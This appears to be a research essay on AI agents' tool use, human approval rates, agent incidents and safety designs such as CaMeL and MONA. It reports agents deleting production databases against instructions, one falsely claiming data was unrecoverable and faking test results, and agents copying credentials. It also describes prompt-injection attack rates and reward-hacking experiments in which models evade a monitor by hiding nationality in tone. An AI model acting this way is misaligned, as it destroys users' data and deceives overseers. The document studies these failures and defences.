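Most published tools only read or analyze, but tools that act account for most downloads. The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

The 65 percent figure probably overstates how often agents change anything. Stein's action category includes code runners in isolated workspaces, which are read-only tools if nothing leaves the workspace. It also includes browser-control tools, even when an agent uses them only to read. Download data existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, although an installation might lead to thousands of calls or none.

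The trend is more reliable than the level, at least for programmers, whose tools made up about 90 percent of server downloads. Higher-stakes tools are also spreading. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Claude classified each call, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. This is compatible with Stein's figures, because editing a file changes it but is usually easy to undo.

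A small share of actions can affect a large share of jobs. If each action had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a job with 40 actions would have about a 27 percent chance of including at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain jobs. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest looked like security tests. Its sample overrepresents jobs with many steps, especially programming, which accounted for nearly half the calls.

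### How people approve actions

Claude Code originally asked for approval before each file edit or command, unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it proceed without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

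Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions were clearly about safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more correction.

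Difficult tasks had less human supervision. On the public interface, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, 67 percent for complex ones, and 73 percent overall. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

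When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to one large decision than to a stream of small ones.

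Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous approval requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, such approvals seem to be a weak safeguard.

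An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, replacing step-by-step approval. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agents run longer, which is a reason to be cautious about its comparison. But 25 percent of interactive sessions already started with permission checks off, so for many users the alternative to an automated check was no check.

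People still decide most of what an agent is supposed to achieve. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made around 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions, and a typical session had about four rounds. A person acting on an oracle's advice would therefore have to take something like 40 steps per session, although read-only tools could handle those that just open files.

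The number of actions an agent takes per prompt is one of the few available measures of the work that an answer-only restriction would return to the user. Experts would be affected most, because their prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was posting publicly about building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted his database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission.

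The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In posts that NDTV reproduced, he also accused the agent of hiding faults behind invented data and false test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". He promised a refund and an investigation.

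Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and developed a mode in which the agent only plans. That mode makes the agent more like Karnofsky's tool. It would have prevented the deletion, but not the false statement about recovery. Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed that statement.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* entry, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token with broad permissions.

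The volume held the live database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, it also held the backups, and Railway's interface deleted everything after a single request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took about nine seconds. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) describes 30 hours of chaos for the business. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand before the data was restored.

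Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. This seems fair, since a narrower token, a confirmation step or a separate backup could each have limited the damage. An oracle could have recommended the same deletion, and a hurried programmer might have followed the advice. But the programmer would have had to find the token, choose the volume and send the request, and could have noticed the mistake at each step.

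The confession in the title of Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the agent's own account of what it did. Such an account is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an error produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation behind the error.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar mistakes. In its examples, one agent deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, and another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a later case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked the attempt.

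Anthropic attributes the logged mistakes to overeagerness, meaning the model was pursuing the user's goal but took steps the user hadn't authorized. This resembles the behavior Soares called wanting, but it requires no hidden goal, and an agent can do serious damage while trying to finish the task it was given.

### Harm from answers alone

Answers have also caused documented harm. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The chatbot couldn't have charged his card, but he bought the ticket on its advice. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

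Flattery can affect many more people at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said the update could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. One cause was a training signal based on users' approval of the answers. The rules for Scientist AI exclude such signals.

Some of the gravest allegations against chatbots concern conversation rather than tool use. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Whatever the court decides, the case shows that whether systems have tools is not enough to rank them by danger. Advice can have irreversible consequences, whereas PocketOS recovered its data.

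Answers can do harm only if people believe them, and people often do. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, review experiments in which users accepted incorrect AI recommendations and adding explanations didn't reliably help. They call a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies "calibration debt". Many good answers can build trust that one rare, serious error doesn't correct. The same process could explain why people approve an agent's commands so readily.

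### Incidents without a count of uses

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if every case is genuine, the count isn't enough to tell how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many jobs the cases came from. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they came from a million jobs, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

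Growth in use also makes trends hard to interpret. Stein found that downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Reported accidents could increase many times over in such a period even if each job became safer.

Incidents are also reported unevenly. When an agent deletes a database, the owner, time and cause are easy to identify, and the loss makes a good story. The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* conveys the loss by itself. By contrast, someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the result. But a company whose agent leaks customer records has reasons to keep quiet.

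Developers' own disclosures don't fill the gap. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents. They found known incidents or security concerns for eight, but an agent with no public record of incidents may have had none, or its developer may not have disclosed them.

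Comparisons within one product can mislead because users choose their own settings. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But these figures cover only flagged sessions, and people who approve actions manually may work on different projects. The paired safety tests avoid this self-selection.

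### How agents exchange information

Agents can exchange information by sending messages. For example, a main agent can hand part of a job to another agent, often called a subagent, and receive a result. Agents can also use shared memory, such as a file or database that several of them read and write. One of a repair firm's agents might record in a shared file that pump B fits a certain dishwasher, and another might order pump B the following week without checking that it fits.

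Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP, which connects an agent to tools. Only six, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, which connects an agent to other agents. Supporting a protocol doesn't prove that an agent uses it, but the gap suggests that at the end of 2025 agents were much better prepared to call tools than to deal with agents from other companies.

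A team of agents can work on several parts of a job at once, and each member can concentrate on less material. A team also usually uses more computing power than a single agent. According to Zhu and Cai, comparisons that give a single agent the same total computing power raise doubts about whether some reported gains come from teamwork. They also cite evidence that agents debating a problem can drift off topic as the discussion gets longer.

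In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, single agents handled much longer tasks when their limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, which shows how large the effect of extra computing could be. A team of 20 agents with 2.5 million tokens each would also have 50 million in total, so if it did better than one agent with 2.5 million, the extra computing might be the whole explanation. A fair test would compare the team with a single agent that could use all 50 million.

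Another possible benefit is that agents can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three agents each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a pump fits, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If all three rely on the same faulty parts list and always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, no better than one agent. Real teams probably fall between these cases. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so agents from different companies may share more weaknesses than a buyer would expect.

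### How errors and hostile instructions spread

Messages between agents can hide who authorized an action. Anthropic points out that a subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so every task looks fully authorized. If the main agent has misunderstood the user, the subagent has no independent record of what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent assigns it, and checks the subagent's actions before the subagent returns its result, in case something it read has redirected it.

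Shared memory can preserve a mistake after its source is gone. Kasneci and Kasneci describe experiments in which false or hostile content entered an agent's memory and affected later sessions, when the agent retrieved it as established knowledge. An oracle with a lasting memory would have the same weakness, but it would lead to bad answers instead of bad actions. The experiments don't establish how often this happens in deployed systems.

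Data can also leak through a combination of individually harmless tools. In an example from *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), one tool stores a password-like key in shared memory, a second copies that memory to a log, and a third sends the log to an outside service. No tool's description mentions sending the key anywhere.

Santra and colleagues analyzed the code of 43 real agents, including nine multi-agent systems. They found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let someone run unauthorized code, and confirmed by hand that each existed. They also built working attacks for ten of the vulnerabilities their analysis found. Nobody knows how many of these weaknesses an attacker has used.

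The same paper cites research in which 10 to 13 percent of MCP tools had descriptions that didn't match their code. This matters even for systems limited to read-only tools, because a tool described as only reading weather data could also send out stored passwords. A developer who wants to restrict a system to reading therefore has to check the tools' code.

Models differ greatly in how readily they follow hostile instructions. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in its announcement of the new default. With approvals and automated checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models. With automated checks switched on, the rate fell to 5.8 percent for Sol and zero for Anthropic's models.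 The tests left out safeguards built into each company's browser extensions, so complete products might perform differently.

A simple model from epidemiology shows why these success rates matter for groups of agents. If each affected agent passes an instruction to *k* others, and each of them follows it with probability *q*, then each affected agent is expected to affect *k* × *q* more. The instruction tends to spread when this is above 1. At a success rate of 19 percent, six contacts per agent would be enough, while at 0.09 percent it would take more than 1,100. Trajectory Labs didn't design its attacks to spread, so these figures only illustrate how much spread depends on the vulnerability of each agent.

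Larger failures are also possible without an attacker. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time. Each withdrawal could be reasonable for the agent's owner, and similar models reading the same news might all decide to make one. Testing one agent wouldn't reveal this danger, and the proof for Scientist AI doesn't address it because it covers only one predictor at a time. Stein calls such risks mostly theoretical and says they have not yet occurred.

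Agents could also be hard to recognize. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT's agent attaches a cryptographic signature that a website can verify. During a sudden wave of withdrawals, a bank might not be able to tell how many came from customers and how many from their agents.

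## Designs between answering and acting, and how they have been tested

Restricting a system to answers removes every freedom, including the harmless ones that account for most of the measured gains from tools. Other designs remove only one freedom, such as changing anything outside a workspace or revising a plan halfway through. The evidence for these designs is very uneven. Several groups have tested Google DeepMind's CaMeL on simulated tasks and attacks, but no one has tested the broadest proposal, a legal limit on certain combinations of abilities.

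### Many services with narrow tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get the benefits of extremely capable AI from a large collection of services, without building one general agent. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and then stops. It has no freedom to enlarge its task or to modify itself. Developers would build each service in roughly the same way:

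1. They define a task with limits on its duration, reach and subject.
2. They train a system on the task, using a score that rewards good results and subtracts something for computing power and unwanted side effects.
3. They test the finished system and release it. It doesn't learn while it works.
4. They collect experience from all the copies in use and train a better version centrally, as makers of self-driving cars do.

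One way to write the score in the second step is *V* − *aR* − *bS*, where *V* is the value of the result, *R* is the resources used, *S* is the harm from side effects, and the developer chooses *a* and *b*. Drexler argues that optimizing more strongly for this kind of score makes a system less dangerous, although people often expect the opposite. If a translation system spends computing time on modeling the stock market, it raises *R* without raising *V*, so training should remove that behavior. Developers can also set *a* far above the market price of computing, purely to shape the system.

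A service can still have broad knowledge. A translation service benefits from knowing chemistry and history, and Drexler sees no reason this knowledge would make it pursue anything beyond the translation. The main drawback is inconvenience, because someone has to divide an open-ended job into bounded tasks before any service can start.

Language models have weakened part of this argument. Drexler expected abilities outside the task to require extra resources, so that efficient training would exclude them. Companies instead found it practical to train one model that can translate, program and negotiate, and to give it a narrow role through its instructions. A translation service built this way is instructed only to translate, but its model can still program and negotiate.

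Drexler also addresses Yudkowsky's worry that a tool scored on its users' outcomes could raise its score by misleading them. Developers could instead score each option by how well it would turn out if the user chose it, so that persuading the user to choose it would not raise the score. This is an improvement, but developers can observe results only for the options people choose, and estimates for the others could be wrong. Drexler concedes that competition may still favor services that produce appealing but misleading messages.

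The main objection is that services might act together as one agent. Drexler replies that a client can consult a service's competitor or ask one service to criticize another's proposal, which nobody can do with a single agent. A service that works as a fixed function also can't bargain with the others. These points show only that a collection of services need not behave like an agent, and a particular collection still might. For example, if a repair firm connects a service that monitors stock, one that places orders, and one that adjusts the ordering rules to raise profit, the resulting loop pursues profit indefinitely even though each task is bounded.

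Drexler accepts that people could combine services to reproduce anything a general agent can do. He says it is a real concern that agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally, and he sees an especially difficult problem in systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money.

Nobody has tested the whole scheme, but one experiment bears on whether dividing up access reduces capability. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. They divided the tools among two to four specialized agents and added a coordinating agent to assign the work. Five models completed an average of 71.7 percent of the tasks this way, compared with 71.0 percent when one agent held all the tools, so the division did not lower the average on these tasks. But the same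 general model filled every role in each run, so the result doesn't show how well systems trained for narrow tasks would do.

### Contained work with a checked result

A second design lets a system do almost anything inside a disposable workspace, but keeps it from changing anything outside. It also removes the need to take the system's word for the result. The procedure is simple:

1. The developer copies the necessary material into the workspace.
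2. The system writes, runs and revises whatever it likes there.
3. The scaffold extracts a result in an agreed format and discards everything else.
4. A separate program, which the system cannot alter, accepts or rejects the result.

Mathematics suits this design best. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a proof assistant, has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the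 two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Nobody has to trust the model to accept this result, because a Lean certificate is equally valid whether the system that wrote the proof was honest, careless or pursuing a hidden goal. But the case is evidence only for the checking half of the design. The certificate would be just as valid if the system had worked with unrestricted internet access, so it doesn't show how well a workspace can contain a capable system.

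People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture, since Lean would also certify a proof of an easier statement. *AutoformBench* used an isolated grader for a similar reason.

A model confined to a disposable workspace can still be very capable in mathematics, since the models in the Lean experiments had nothing more. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true could receive just the word "proved", without the proof. This resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, but avoids the danger of self-fulfilling answers, because people's reactions to an answer can't change whether a theorem is true.

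Few other fields have a checker this good.

| Field | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Lean | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Software | Tests, or a proof that the program meets a specification | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Engineering and maintenance | Simulation | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
| Medicine and materials | Experiments | Rare or slow effects |
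| Law, policy and personal advice | People's judgment | Persuasive mistakes |

Simulation is a useful middle case between answering and acting. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that monitors the electric power systems of a fleet of service vehicles. When one vehicle overheats, the agent identifies recent fast charging in hot weather as a possible cause and tests that explanation on a simulated copy. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervising program authorizes a reversible cut in power and alerts a person. If any check fails, the agent takes no action and a person takes over. The design is sensible, but if the simulation leaves out the real cause of the overheating, the system could approve the wrong remedy.

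An experiment is a better check than a simulation, but it acts on the world. Yudkowsky's cancer-curing protein is hard to evaluate without making it, which means acting outside the contained workspace. For a city's flood policy or a legal strategy, there is often no agreed way to decide whether an answer is right. A contained system in these fields is an oracle with better research tools, and its readers can still be persuaded by wrong answers.

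### Plans that need permission

Contained work doesn't help when the useful result is itself an action, such as ordering a pump. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose such actions and that something outside it grant permission. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions would need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. Because people approve agents' requests so habitually, much depends on what fixed rules can do without human approval.

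CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-studied example. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2025 to protect agents from indirect prompt injection. It removes the agent's freedom to add new steps because of something it reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program, before any tool runs. It never sees the web pages, emails or files that the plan will deal with.
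2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, fixed rules inspect the labels and allow or refuse the call.

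For the broken dishwasher, the plan might be to find the part number in the manual, collect prices from three shops, and order the cheapest pump if it costs less than $80. A hostile shop could win the order by listing a false price, but its page couldn't make the system search the owner's mailbox, because the plan has no such step. A rule could also require the delivery address to come from the owner.

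This arrangement restores part of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool. The plan is readable, and it is the program that will actually run. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to check plans before anything happens. Their extension converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses a mathematical tool called a model checker to search for a path that breaks a rule. One of their examples is a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network:

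Always (disconnected → approved).

If some path violates the rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It can also save work, since CaMeL alone might run a long investigation before detecting that the final step lacks approval.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's capability vary widely. Debenedetti and colleagues, who introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested it on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage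 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The worst results for CaMeL come from developers of rival systems. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system completed 59. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks tested. Rival developers have little reason to tune CaMeL, which needs careful preparation. Its planning model must write code to handle each tool's output without seeing it, so the tool descriptions must specify the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information, as the original evaluation had done.

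The loss in performance probably depends mostly on how predictable the task is. CaMeL does well if a person could write out the steps in advance, but badly if the steps are in the material the agent reads, as when a user asks it to open an email and follow the instructions in it.

Operating a computer through its screen is a hard case, because an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding on each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model prepare for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo, and about half of a plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On the OSWorld tests, the best configuration kept 57 percent of leading models' performance. That is more than one might expect from a planner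 that can't see the screen, but few businesses would accept such a loss without a strong reason.

CaMeL protects well against attacks in tests. None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* evaluation succeeded against it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without protection and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used CaMeL. Most of this reduction came from older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against such models, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgment still has some value.

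The remaining 0.2 percent comes from a weakness in combining agents. One agent can treat outside text correctly as data, then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, a hierarchy of two or more such agents loses the guarantee if any tool returns untrusted data. Their fix keeps instructions and outside data in separate channels when one agent calls another. It stopped every attack in the test and lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The proof also supports the objection to Drexler, since it shows that a system built from safe agents isn't automatically safe.

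CaMeL controls which steps can occur, but a false value can still make the system take the wrong approved branch. Its rules about who may read which data are meant to limit such damage, but most of these experiments ran without them. A more basic limit is that CaMeL guards against hostile outsiders but trusts its planning model. A planner with a hidden goal could write a harmful plan, and only the fixed rules could block it.

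### Rewards that stop at the next step

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a training method intended to avoid producing such a planner. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025). It removes the opportunity for a system to learn a strategy from that strategy's eventual results. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood them.

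Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action at step *i* according to its immediate reward plus everything expected to follow:

*r*ᵢ + E[*r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *r*_T].

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, *A*ᵢ:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be before seeing its results. The system can still learn to take actions that help much later, as long as the overseer can see why they would.

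The simplest of the three experiments takes place on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.90. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in both boxes, which might take 25 steps and earn 1.75. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to block the camera. With MONA, the later points don't count toward the reward for moving to the camera, and the overseer has no reason to approve of that move.

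In a version with a neural network, ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent. MONA produced the intended behavior 99.9 percent of the time and no reward hacking. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed these figures from DeepMind's published data.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In contained work, too, a check is of little use if the system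 can influence it.

In the other experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

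In the two language-model experiments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of that difference unusually well, but each task had just two steps and the researchers designed the tasks so that cheating would be rewarded.

MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer based its approval on running a frozen copy of the decision-maker and observing its decision. Reward hacking returned because actual outcomes were influencing the first step again. Making approval depend more on outcomes generally raises the measured reward but weakens the protection, until MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

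A real overseer would also be less reliable than the one in the grid experiment, which had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with two trained models that estimated how likely a move was to lead to good behavior or to cheating. The best run had no reward hacking but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor score may come mostly from too little training. It is still unclear whether a learned overseer can prevent reward hacking while letting the agent do the intended task well.

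Training with MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, and such discoveries are a large part of Gwern's case for agents. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

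MONA also leaves several dangers in place. A system can still earn approval by misleading the overseer about a single step, so training can still reward flattery. The system may also have acquired a long-term goal in another way, such as through pretraining. And developers have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable. Scientist AI's training rule is stricter and would forbid MONA's approval scores wherever they depend on an answer's effect on a human judge.

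### A legal limit on combining three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit that would apply to every developer. He treats autonomy, generality and high intelligence as separate properties and argues that the danger is greatest when a system has all three. Developers could build systems with any two of them under suitable rules. For example, a self-driving car could be autonomous and highly skilled because its abilities are narrow, and a general system could be very knowledgeable if people direct what it does.

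Under the proposal, companies would account for the computing power they use to train and run large models. Governments would cap it, and Aguirre suggests limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Licensing and safety requirements would be stricter for systems with more of the three properties.

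A limit on capable, general agents that act without waiting for a person would leave much of the value of AI available, including all the contained work in mathematics. It would affect the tasks that need such an agent. No country appears to have adopted this limit, so there is no experience of how it would work.

The most practical objection concerns enforcement, and autonomy is the hardest property to control. A model could pass inspection as an oracle and become an agent the same day if someone added a scaffold like AutoGPT. A regulator would have to oversee scaffolds and uses as well as models, which is difficult once anyone can download a model's weights.

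A cap on computing power partly avoids this problem, since data centers are easier to find than scaffolds. But it would limit very large oracles along with agents if it applied to every model, and better algorithms would steadily weaken it. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, after two years a developer could get the same performance with one thirty-sixth of the computing power. Regulators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ operations to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ to keep the same limit on capability. The estimate is very uncertain, so they would also have trouble knowing how far to lower the cap.

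The other objection is that a country that accepts the limit could fall behind one that doesn't, especially in a conflict, where an agent that can respond without consulting anyone has an advantage. Aguirre replies that a system nobody can control would not benefit the country that built it, and that an agreement could be verified because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. The first argument is persuasive only to governments that believe control would fail, since a government that expects to keep control still has reason to continue.

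Drexler thought the pressure was weaker, because collections of services could provide whatever a general agent could. If he was right, countries would give up little under Aguirre's limit and might accept it readily. If autonomous agents come to dominate, as Genewein and colleagues predict, countries would give up a lot, and governments would be under constant pressure to relax the limit.

### The designs by access level

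A developer could combine several of these designs, for example by training a planning model with MONA and then running it inside CaMeL. The designs restrict different things, so some cover a range of access levels.

| Design | Access levels it allows | What it rules out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Answers alone, or answers with read-only tools | Training on the effects of its answers | Proofs that rest on untested assumptions |
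| Bounded services | Any level for a single service; a connected collection exchanges information | Enlarging the task or self-modification | One test of dividing tools among agents |
| Contained work with a checked result | Answers with read-only tools | Outside changes and unchecked results | Lean experiments and certified proofs |
| Planning separated from authorization | Proposes actions if a person decides; acts alone if fixed rules decide; exchanges information if the rules cover every agent | Actions without permission and, in CaMeL, new steps prompted by outside text | Simulated tasks and attacks in several independent evaluations |
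| MONA | Any level, because it changes only training | Learning strategies from later rewards | Three small experiments and a smaller follow-up |
| Aguirre's limit | Up to proposing actions for systems that are both general and highly capable; any level for others | Combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence | None |
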